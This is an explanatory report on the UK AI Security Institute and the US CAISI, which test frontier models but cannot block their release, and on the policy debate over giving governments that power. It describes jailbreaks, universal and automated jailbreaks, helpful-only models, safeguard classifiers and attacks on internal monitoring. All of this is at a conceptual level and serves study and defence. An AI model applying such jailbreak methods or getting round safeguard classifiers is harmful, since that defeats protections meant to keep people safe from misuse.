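# Government AI testing institutes without authority to block model releases

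## The two institutes and their powers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test the most advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weak protections against misuse. Developers often voluntarily give them access to a model before its public release, but neither institute has legal authority to forbid, delay, restrict or reverse a release. If AISI's testers found that a member of the public could use a new model to plan a serious cyber-attack, they could tell the company and ministers, but the company could still put the model on sale the next day.

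Because the institutes cannot block a release, the effect of a finding (a weakness or dangerous capability that a tester reports to a developer or a government) depends largely on what the developer chooses to do about it. Some people think this works well enough, and others want governments to be able to block releases.

### Britain's institute

AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that AI's abilities were accelerating. "The pace of development was surprising even to them," Sunak recalled in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). He announced the institute in November 2023, at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park.

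*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, states that the institute "is not a regulator", will not aim to designate any system as safe, and "will not hold responsibility for any release decisions". Its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Most testing of the top models happened inside the companies that built them, and nobody outside could verify the results. Some tests for national-security dangers also need secret knowledge that only governments have. The department expected better information to help companies and governments make better decisions.

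In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said that the team's work dealt with chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. He added that a new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office. Kyle presented these as the priorities the team had always had, which is not quite accurate, since the 2023 paper had listed biased outputs, discrimination and effects on democracy among the subjects of early tests.

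In July 2026 the prime minister divided the science department's functions among other ministries. AISI also moved, to the Cabinet Office, close to the centre of government, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, signed a *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) at the end of November.

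The AI Security Institute (AISI) is well resourced by the standards of government research. A mid-2026 version of its *About* page lists funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public supercomputers. In October 2026, HM Treasury announced a further £120 million for the institute (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

### America's institute

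CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up after Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Commerce Department. President Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, but the institute remained in place.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation under the guise of national security. CAISI would be industry's main point of contact in government for testing. It would make voluntary agreements with developers and concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as those involving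 cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also evaluate foreign models and look for backdoors in the systems of America's adversaries. CAISI seems poorly suited to be a licensing authority, because it would also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

In autumn 2026, NIST's center was given its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses the president's preferred term for AI. The mandate on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page matches the 2025 version almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

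CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The article also reported that the "tiny" division had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. CAISI had still completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models by November 2025, according to a minister's answer in the House of Lords in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). One figure counts evaluations and the other counts models, so they don't show which institute does more.

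### What the agreements provide

The first American agreements date from August 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release, and the two sides would research risks and ways to reduce them. The institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to offer feedback on "potential safety improvements". NIST announced no duty to act on the feedback, and such memoranda are not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

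Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, bringing the number of developers to five. According to a spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), the older partnerships were renegotiated to fit Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI plan, and continued under "updated MOUs".

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. CAISI has also evaluated leading models that were still unreleased at the time of the announcement. Although this access can be deep, the whole arrangement is voluntary, and its stated aims are sharing information, helping the government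 understand what AI can do, and "driving voluntary product improvements".

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observed that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not cover every frontier developer or provide for public transparency about the tests. Meta was not among the five in May. It did sign the White House accord of 29 September 2026, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Nvidia, but that accord is separate from CAISI's testing agreements. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, describe it as a set of voluntary commitments to safety practices.

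AISI's work with developers is also voluntary. Its September 2025 post *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing voluntary collaborations" and credits both companies with giving it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *Blog* lists a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft on 5 May 2026, the day CAISI announced its own.

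Neither institute can demand a model, attach conditions to its release or forbid the release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that AISI has no legal power to compel companies to share models and relies on the labs' goodwill. They admire the institute's record but think the access it depends on has been under threat. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published the same month by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, discusses the missing powers under separate headings for the lack of statutory access to models, for safety evidence before release and for a "power to stop".

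The institutes can test a model without anyone's consent only if its developer has published its weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone can then download and run it. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 after the Chinese company Z.ai published its weights in June 2026, so the model was already available to the public when CAISI tested it.

### Testing what a model can do, and who can get it to

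The institutes run two kinds of test that are easily confused. A capability test measures what a model can do, for example how far it can get into a mock company network. A safeguard test checks whether a determined person can get dangerous help from a model whose developer has tried to prevent it. Safeguards include training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and banning accounts. AISI's founding paper separated the two, listing "dual-use capabilities" and "system safety and security" under different headings.

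Capability tests on the ordinary version of a model can give misleading results. If a tester asks how to make a nerve agent and the model refuses, the tester does not learn whether it could have answered correctly. A helpful-only model, a version with the refusals removed, is useful because it tries to answer the question, and a chemist can then check whether the answer is right.

For a safeguard test, the tester wants the model's refusals left in, along with all the other protections it will have once it is on sale. These often include a classifier, a separate model that reads requests or answers and blocks the dangerous ones. If the main model starts to write out the nerve-agent recipe, the classifier cuts it off mid-sentence. The tester then red-teams the whole system, which means attacking it to find its weaknesses before real attackers do.

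The attacker is looking for a jailbreak, a way to get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. For example, a model might refuse a plain question but answer when the user claims to be a lecturer setting a chemistry exam. That trick may fail on the next question. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of dangerous requests. The attacker can paste the same text above questions about nerve agents, anthrax and breaking into a bank, and get a useful answer each time. This is much more serious for the developer, because someone planning an attack needs many answers and will not want to invent a new trick for each one.

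### When "it can't" stops being true

The balance between these two kinds of test has shifted because developers can no longer always defend a release as they once could.

The old defence is easiest to see in a safety case, which AISI defines as a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. In November 2024 the institute published a template for an "inability" safety case about cyber-attacks. The argument is that an attacker would need the model to have certain skills to do serious harm with it, and that competent testers bypassed the model's refusals and tried hard to draw out those skills, but failed. Even an attacker who defeats every safeguard would therefore gain little, so the developer can release the model.

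This argument is attractive partly because it does not depend on the quality of the safeguards. If a model can't do anything dangerous, jailbreaking it causes little more than embarrassment. The founding paper stated in 2023 that existing safeguards could not stop determined people from misusing AI systems. That was tolerable while the systems had fairly little to offer a weapons-maker or a skilled hacker.

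The second step of the argument was always weak, because a model may fail a test only because the testers did not try hard enough. AISI reported in 2026 that letting AI agents use more computing power on a task changed both their measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve. A model that looks incapable when tested with little computing power may be capable with more.

AISI tests models on simulated cyber-attacks that take many steps. In spring 2026 it found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had improved significantly on them, and soon afterwards OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one from end to end. The length of the cyber tasks that models could finish on their own had been doubling every few months, and the doubling was getting faster. A model that completes a simulation might still fail against a real bank or hospital, but its developer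 can no longer rely on the argument that the model is incapable of such an attack.

The remaining argument is that the model could help with an attack, but the people who would misuse it can't get that help, or can't get enough of it before someone notices. AISI published an example of such an argument, for safeguards against misuse, in May 2025. The argument depends entirely on the classifier, the refusals and the account bans, so a universal jailbreak threatens all of it.

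The evidence for this argument also becomes outdated faster. A fair capability test of a finished model should stay roughly accurate until someone finds a better way to use the model. A safeguard test shows only whether particular attackers got through in the time they had, and the next attacker may know something new. In February 2026, AISI described Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. This gave any developer that had passed a safeguard test the month before a reason to repeat it.

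Capability tests are still needed because they show how much dangerous capability the safeguards have to contain. A model's inability to cause a kind of harm also remains a good reason to release it, whether because the model is weaker or because even the best models still fail at the tasks involved.

### The stages of a release and the fate of a finding

Developers usually release a new model in stages, so what a finding can change depends on when it arrives.

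The developer's own staff use a model first. At this stage, it may already be writing code inside the company, watched by internal monitoring systems. AISI has begun to test those systems at some companies by attacking them. Vetted organisations, known as trusted partners, may get the model next, either before the public or instead of it. A firm that runs critical infrastructure, for example, might use it to look for holes in its own defences. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, asks developers to give the US government 30 days of access to certain models before trusted partners get them, though developers may decline. The model then becomes generally available, so anyone with an account can use it. Both institutes may continue testing it while it remains on the market.

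Pre-deployment testing means testing before the public can use a model. Hundreds of the developer's staff, and perhaps some outside companies, may already be using the model every day during testing. The Commons committee identified the lack of controls on internal deployment as a separate gap.

A developer can respond to a tester's finding in five ways. It can fix the weakness, for example by retraining the classifier that missed an attack. It can delay the release, most obviously to make time for a fix. It can narrow access, perhaps by keeping the model with trusted partners or withholding a risky feature from ordinary accounts. It can withdraw a model already in use. Or it can change nothing and release the model, or keep it on sale, as planned.

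The choice among these depends partly on the kind of test. A jailbreak exposes a specific flaw that the developer can try to fix. A dangerous capability is harder to patch, because much the same skill helps an attacker break into a network and helps the network's owner defend it. The developer can filter the training data, and AISI found in October 2026 that such filtering was effective in open-weight protein models, though not necessarily durable if someone trained the model further. More often, it makes sense to change when the model is released, who gets it, and with which safeguards. Once the weights are published, the developer loses that option, because it can take down the download page but can't recall the copies.

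The outcomes also differ greatly in how much they disrupt the company's business. Retraining a classifier takes some engineers away from other work. A delay can lose customers to a competitor, and a withdrawal breaks the products customers have built on the model. The US government forced Anthropic to suspend access to its most capable models in June 2026, using powers that CAISI does not have. A company that fixes every jailbreak an institute sends it may be sincere about safety, and may still refuse the first time a tester suggests delaying a model for three months.

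## The case for testing by agreement

People who distrust AI companies can still support testers without a veto. Supporters argue that testers find more flaws, and get more of them fixed, when companies have no reason to hide anything from them. They add that licensing would slow good products and make governments answerable for models they barely understand. OpenAI, Anthropic, AISI and the Trump administration have each made some of these arguments, though not all the same ones.

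### What a company will show a partner

An ordinary attacker sees only a model's answers, but the government testers who worked with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 saw much more. OpenAI reports in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it gave them access to unreleased versions of its safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. Anthropic reports in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it gave them its notes on known weaknesses and direct access to its classifiers' scores. By comparing scores between attempts, a tester can tell whether an attack is getting closer to working.

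Developers might share less of this with a regulator that could block a launch, because a list of known weaknesses would also be a list of grounds for blocking it. The company would presumably hand over whatever the law required, but its lawyers would read the requirement narrowly and its engineers might stop volunteering guesses about where a classifier is weak. OpenAI also built custom set-ups for AISI and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. This sort of cooperation is harder to require by law than the handover of documents.

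Companies also want to keep their secrets from one another. In 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology suggested that the institute could be a "trusted intermediary", because competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what developers tell each other directly. This is a good reason to keep what companies share confidential, but regulators with legal powers can do that too.

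### Why banks and airlines still talk to their regulators

Giving an institute the power to block model releases need not end companies' candour, and might even encourage it. Banks share their records with supervisors who can punish them, and airlines share maintenance records with authorities that can ground their aircraft. They do so partly because of the threat of punishment, since a bank that hides its bad loans may end up in much worse trouble than one that admits to them.

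One reply is that those regulators can compel access. If a bank won't produce a file, its supervisor can demand it. AISI and CAISI can't, so giving them only a veto could backfire, because a developer could avoid it by not submitting the model. This is a strong argument against adding only a veto to the present agreements, but not against a law that provides both compulsory access and a power to block.

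The other reply is that bank and aviation regulators can apply settled standards. A bank supervisor can compare a bank's capital with a published minimum, and an aircraft inspector knows what load a wing must bear. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as AISI was then called, wrote that safety testing had "virtually no established standards of best practice". It did not guarantee that its feedback to developers was accurate, and it kept the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests. A company whose release was blocked would want to see the test it had failed, and a court probably would too.

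The science has advanced since 2024, but the standards are still unsettled. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026, the government promised that AISI would publish details of new international standards for discussion. It asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, but did not require them to accept it. But a government that waits for standards before granting powers may wait a long time, because an agency that never has to pass or fail a model has less reason to agree on a pass mark.

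Aviation also offers some support for testing by agreement. Crews can report mistakes with some protection from punishment, because a pilot who expects to lose a licence over an error may keep quiet about it. A government could copy this by keeping its testers separate from its enforcers.

Developers may not believe in the separation, however. *Our First Year*, a 2024 review by Ilott and Leung, then AISI's director and chief technology officer, said that the institute's evaluations help governments decide "if, when and how to intervene". In June 2026 the US government intervened against Anthropic. A developer that shares confidential information with CAISI is already sharing it with a government that can take its models off the market.

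Ilott and Leung welcomed the government's plan to put AISI on a statutory footing, as a step towards the "power and independence" it needed. A statutory footing could mean much less than a veto, perhaps only a secure legal basis and clear rules for access. But they didn't think legal status would ruin AISI's relations with developers. They expected the law to make it clearer to developers how to work with the institute, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that any legal power would frighten developers off.

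British ministers have also argued for building expertise before relying on legal powers. Narayan (2026) recalled in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech he gave as AI minister, that early laws to protect children in mills achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them. Parliament created a factory inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. This history is a good argument for having AISI in place before passing an AI law, but a weak one for leaving AISI without powers, since the inspectors' job was to enforce the law.

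### Quick fixes and repeated tests

OpenAI's staff met AISI's roughly once a week from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 that August, and Anthropic kept channels open for daily contact during critical phases. When CAISI found a way to take over sessions of ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites on its user's behalf, OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. A formal procedure would probably take longer, because the tester would write a report, the company would get time to respond, and an official would rule on any dispute, perhaps before the flaw was fixed.

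A regulator with the power to block releases could also settle flaws informally. If its testers found 41 flaws, settled 40 in weekly calls and issued a formal notice only for the last one, the power to block would have slowed the work very little. Defenders of the agreements can reply that engineers would be more guarded when discussing the other 40, because anything they admitted on a call might end up in a formal notice. That is plausible, but neither institute has had the power to block, so there is no direct comparison.

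The one-day repair is also weaker evidence than it looks. The day is counted from when CAISI reported the flaws, and by then CAISI was attacking a product that OpenAI had already released. Fixing them took some engineers' time, so we can infer little from it about how OpenAI would respond to a request to postpone a launch.

The evidence is better for the claim that ongoing testing finds more than a single test before launch. OpenAI concluded that long partnerships "can go deeper and yield more value" than isolated tests. Anthropic agreed, explaining that outside teams come to know the system well enough to find its more complex flaws. Its testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong defences. One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards rather than just patch that one flaw. Both companies like these arrangements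 and would presumably prefer them to a veto, but their explanation makes sense, and new kinds of attack keep appearing after a model's launch.

Still, this argument is about when to test, and a government with the power to block releases could also test continuously. Medicines regulators, for example, keep monitoring drugs after approving them. A power to withdraw a model at any time would suit continuous testing better than a single decision on launch day would.

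The remaining worry is staffing. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute (AISI) said it lacked the capacity to evaluate every released model. If the law required a ruling on each one, testers might spend their time on paperwork and appeals instead of attacking classifiers. But AISI has much more money now, and a law could let it choose which models to rule on.

### Who answers for the model

AISI doesn't vouch for the models it tests. Ilott and Leung wrote that its tests are not "government safety certificates", and the institute called its work a "secondary check" in 2024.

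If the government had the power to block a model and didn't use it, many people would take the release as approval. That approval could give false comfort, because testing is still immature. Suppose someone then used the model to shut down a hospital's computers. The developer would point out that the government had let the model through. The developer might also have checked the model less carefully because it expected officials to catch anything serious.

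Companies can still borrow some of the government's authority. OpenAI reported AISI's view that OpenAI's safeguards were "substantially strengthened" during their work together, which a customer could easily mistake for an endorsement. Declining to vouch for a model also protects ministers more obviously than it protects the public. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". The company is left to decide what to do about a dangerous model if the government does not.

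Ilott and Leung would answer that the companies are "ultimately responsible for the safety of their models". That seems right, since the developer built the system and knows it best. But a government can leave that responsibility with the developer and still occasionally block a release, just as a food inspector can close one restaurant without vouching for the others. The argument therefore works well against requiring a licence for every model, but much less well against a power to stop a few of them.

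### What licensing would cost

The Trump administration's objection to licensing is mainly economic. The purpose clause of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), attributes America's lead in AI to its talent and its refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The order sets up voluntary testing and states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. In the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the administration said that government should partner with innovators and that it was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". Trump had backed out of signing a similar draft on 21 May over concerns that it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to the law firm Crowell's client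 note *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Delaying a model's release can reduce safety as well as cost money. A model that finds security flaws in software helps the people defending that software, and the order calls for officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such tools where appropriate. While a licensing office holds the model, those defenders go without it.

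Licensing may also favour large firms, because much of the cost is the same whatever the firm's size. An application that takes ten people six months would occupy a third of the staff at a start-up of 30, but less than 1% at a company with thousands.

But few start-ups build models that anyone proposes to license. The order singles out "covered frontier models", whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold, and a licensing law could draw a similar line. A voluntary scheme is also easier for some developers to join than for others. Taft, another law firm, advised its clients in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* that taking part "may become an industry norm", and a small developer might struggle to meet that norm too.

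Supporters of the voluntary approach can reply that abilities only the largest firms can afford to build today may soon be cheap, so a fixed threshold would cover more small companies every year. That is a real problem, though lawmakers could require regular reviews of the threshold. The overall cost of licensing is hard to estimate, and neither the order nor the fact sheet gives a figure.

Britain also worries about losing access to AI models, because most leading developers are American or Chinese. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC on 6 December 2026 that a legal step would be "counterproductive" if Britain "lost access to the frontier models" (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*). *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (Business Quarter, 2026) describes this as a rejection of calls to require independent testing by law.

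Reynolds may be right that Britain has less leverage than the United States. But a developer that left Britain would give up its customers there, and it is unclear how demanding a testing law would have to be to make leaving seem worthwhile. Avoiding legislation also hasn't guaranteed early access for Britain's testers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that AISI's access was interrupted for 17 days in autumn 2026 after a White House request.

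### What would count against the agreements

If the case for testing by agreement is right, developers should act on serious findings without being forced to, and testers should keep their access even after they report bad news.

Patched jailbreaks are only a weak test of the first prediction, because almost everyone expects a company to fix an embarrassing flaw when the fix is easy. A stronger test would be a case where testers found a dangerous capability a week before launch and the only good response was to delay. If the developer waited, with competitors close behind and no law requiring it, that would strongly support the view. If it released the model unchanged, with no good technical answer to the testers, that would count heavily against the view. One such release could be a misjudgement, but that explanation would be hard to defend if several companies did the same.

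The worst sign for access would be a developer that stopped sharing models after a critical result. A developer could also withdraw more quietly, by sending models too late for proper testing or by no longer providing helpful-only versions. The 17-day interruption is ambiguous, because the White House requested it and access later resumed. But it shows that AISI may need the American government's goodwill as well as the developers'.

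The claim that developers are more candid with testers who cannot block a release could also prove wrong. If a country gave its testers a veto and developers still shared the same prototypes and internal notes, the main reason for withholding the veto would no longer hold.

Outsiders may struggle to observe any of this. AISI can't publish all its results because they often contain sensitive material, so a developer could ignore a serious finding without the public hearing of it. The absence of known refusals is therefore only modest evidence that developers act on what testers tell them.

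## The case for a power to block

A developer deciding whether to release its own model stands to earn money from every week the model is on sale, while much of the harm from a serious misuse would fall on people who never bought the product, such as the patients of a hospital whose computers stop working. People who want governments to be able to block releases argue that developers will sometimes put that income ahead of a tester's finding unless somebody with authority can act on it.

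The courts could correct part of this by making the developer pay afterwards. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal AI law includes liability for severe harms. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) considers this the hardest part to define. But a lawsuit works only if the victim can trace the attack to a particular model and the company can afford the damages, and an engineered disease could cost more than any AI company is worth.

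Competition can discourage a company from delaying a dangerous model. Suppose testers tell a company that its new model can plan a serious cyber-attack, and that a fix would take two months. A rival is about to launch a model that is just as dangerous. The company might prefer that both of them wait, but if it waits alone, it loses customers and the public is hardly any safer. A law that binds both companies would solve this problem.

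In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real". He also thinks that companies can push each other to improve safety, because rivals take an interest in a safety practice once it starts attracting recruits. Many people in the industry still seem to want outside help. According to IFP, an American think tank, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called in July 2026 for the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. They were asking about the speed of research, not a veto over releases, but they apparently didn't expect their employers to slow down alone.

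When testing is voluntary, a company under this pressure can decline the test, or take it and ignore the result. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, writes that AI labs "can walk away at any time", and that Americans would not accept this from other industries whose products might threaten their safety. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman who co-chairs the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, raised the second problem when he criticised Executive Order 14409 for the "absence of clear guidance on how identified threats would be addressed", as reported in JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*.

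Sexton compares AI models with cars, medicines and nuclear technology, all of which he says the United States vets before they reach the public. The comparison works for medicines but less well for cars, because American carmakers certify their own vehicles and the regulator relies mainly on recalls. A government could similarly have the power to pull a dangerous model from the market without having to approve every model in advance.

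### Amodei's proposal

In 2023 and 2024, Amodei did not yet want binding rules because he thought nobody understood the risks well enough to write good ones. Anthropic instead supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and tests. In June 2026, he argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the risks had arrived. His main evidence was Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, whose skill at finding security flaws had alarmed governments and banks. He thought biological risks might soon follow.

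Amodei modeled his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. A qualified third party would test the largest models for four dangers: cyber-attacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government would then have "the power to block or deter deployment" of a model if it judged, based on those tests, that the model posed unacceptable risks. Amodei wanted the law to limit this power to the four dangers and to protect developers against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

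Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published with the essay, gives the details. The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An independent evaluator would see their most capable models and unredacted risk reports and publish its own review.

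A government agency could step in on any of four grounds:

- The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
- The developer's own assessment, or the evaluator's, found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards on.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on further model releases until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use.

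Anthropic's framework is weaker than the comparison with aircraft suggests. An airliner can't carry paying passengers until the regulator has certified it. Under the framework, a developer could apparently release a model before the agency acts, and the word "deter" would allow a law that imposes fines but includes no power to block. An order to block a model would come too late if the developer had already published its weights. Anthropic presents these measures as options lawmakers can combine, and suggests lawmakers might start with a lighter version and revisit it as evaluators gain experience.

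According to a summary by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, Amodei's November essay goes further and would also let the government stop a training run inside the company, under a defined administrative process. Parekh thinks this comes close to a licence to train. This power would cover models that a company uses internally for months before any customer sees them, which a power over releases would miss.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that the June proposals went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. It predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The suspicion is reasonable, since a large company can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a growing rival can. But the thresholds would exempt most small firms, and the rules would bind Anthropic itself. Anthropic's motives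 are also weak evidence of whether the argument from competition is right.

### Legislators, campaigners and OpenAI

In July 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives. As Sexton describes the bill, the government would license private auditors to check AI companies' safety claims and procedures. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it to the commerce secretary, who could suspend or restrict the model, even during development.

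Sexton objects that nobody would have to decide, before launch, whether to block a model. The bill's emergency brake would help with a model that was plainly about to cause a disaster, but much less with one that made attacks somewhat easier for thousands of people, because there might be no single danger that looked imminent.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees an appetite for "heavy-handed" AI regulation among members of the Congress that sits from January 2027. But he expects any law will have to survive the veto of a president who prefers light regulation.

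British supporters of a power to block have made less progress. The campaign group ControlAI has lobbied MPs and peers for binding rules on the most powerful systems, and the Commons business committee considers the lack of a "power to stop" a gap in the law. Ministers have so far refused even to make independent testing compulsory.

OpenAI's June blueprint would make a CAISI test compulsory before release, but CAISI could not block the model, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. A company could no longer decline the test, but it could still release a model that CAISI found dangerous. This conflicts with OpenAI's statement in the same blueprint that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group", because one company would still decide whether to release the model.

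Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, came closer to the idea of a block in November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. They proposed "evolving limits", under which developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold. They suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick.

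The essay *People must remain in control of the future* does not propose that a government enforce its limits on how much smarter than people AI can get. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that it calls for the AI labs to agree on the limits, and Parekh notes that it includes no waiting period or means of enforcement. Downes (2026), in a short commentary of the same title as the essay, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh, because a public commitment gives staff and customers something to hold the company to. But a voluntary agreement is still vulnerable to the competition it is meant to restrain, because the first lab to fall behind has the strongest reason to leave, and the others then have a reason to follow.

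Perplexity is also an awkward basis for a block. It measures general ability, and two models with the same score could differ greatly in their skill at breaking into networks. A regulator that wanted to stop cyber-attacks would still need to test for that skill.

### Who should hold the power

The simplest answer is to give the testers the power to block releases. Sexton presents this as one of two good options for the United States. CAISI already knows the models, and it is in the same department as the office that runs export controls. It could also use classified information more easily than a private auditor. But the power would be directly under the White House, and developers might stop speaking freely to testers who could block their products.

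If a separate regulator held the power to block, the testers would remain advisers. Anthropic's framework works roughly like this, and in one version the agency would have to ask a court for every remedy. Anthropic also suggests that the agency should be able to act only on the four listed grounds, not on its own view of a model's risk. This would protect developers from a hostile official, but if the evaluator wrongly cleared a model, the agency could do nothing about the danger, even if its own experts disagreed with the evaluator.

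Security agencies are best placed to know what an attacker could do with a model. Under the executive order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles America's electronic spying and code-breaking, already sets the classified standard for covered frontier models and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because outsiders cannot catch the director's mistakes.

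At present a mistake would do a developer little harm, since it would only lead the government to ask for early access, which the developer could refuse. A mistake would do much more harm if the government had the power to block releases. One official could write a secret threshold, announce that a model had crossed it and keep the model off the market, and the company might never learn what test it had failed.

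The Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to use outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they authorise cloud services for government use.

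This would be a good check on honest mistakes but a poorer one on political pressure. Even laboratories independent of OpenAI would not be independent of the Defense Department, which includes the NSA and would choose the assessors and pay for much of their other work.

If one body tests models and another decides whether to block them, both need technical staff, and a small government may also struggle to hire two good teams. Suppose a tester reports that a jailbreak succeeds in three attempts out of a hundred. An official with no experience of testing might find that reassuring, not realizing that an attacker can run the same prompt a thousand times overnight.

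The most important separation is between the person who sets the standard and the person who applies it, because an official who can move the threshold after seeing a result can reach any verdict. A published standard, fixed in advance, would prevent much of this adjustment even if one agency did all the work. Where the standard has to stay secret, as it may for cyber-attacks, outside assessors with security clearance are a sensible substitute for publication.

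### Objections to the power

The most serious worry about a power to block is that it could be misused politically. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export-control law to force two Anthropic models offline during a wider quarrel between the company and the administration. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* described a "cloud of suspicion" that senior officials were choosing favourites for personal and political reasons. A new power to block would give an administration another way to choose favourites.

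Sexton supports a statute on the grounds that a standing government veto "is already the status quo", so the choice is between a veto with rules and one without them. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, likewise argues that if Washington means to switch models on and off, Congress should set meaningful standards and a defined process. Anthropic's framework would require the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standards and would give developers fast access to the courts.

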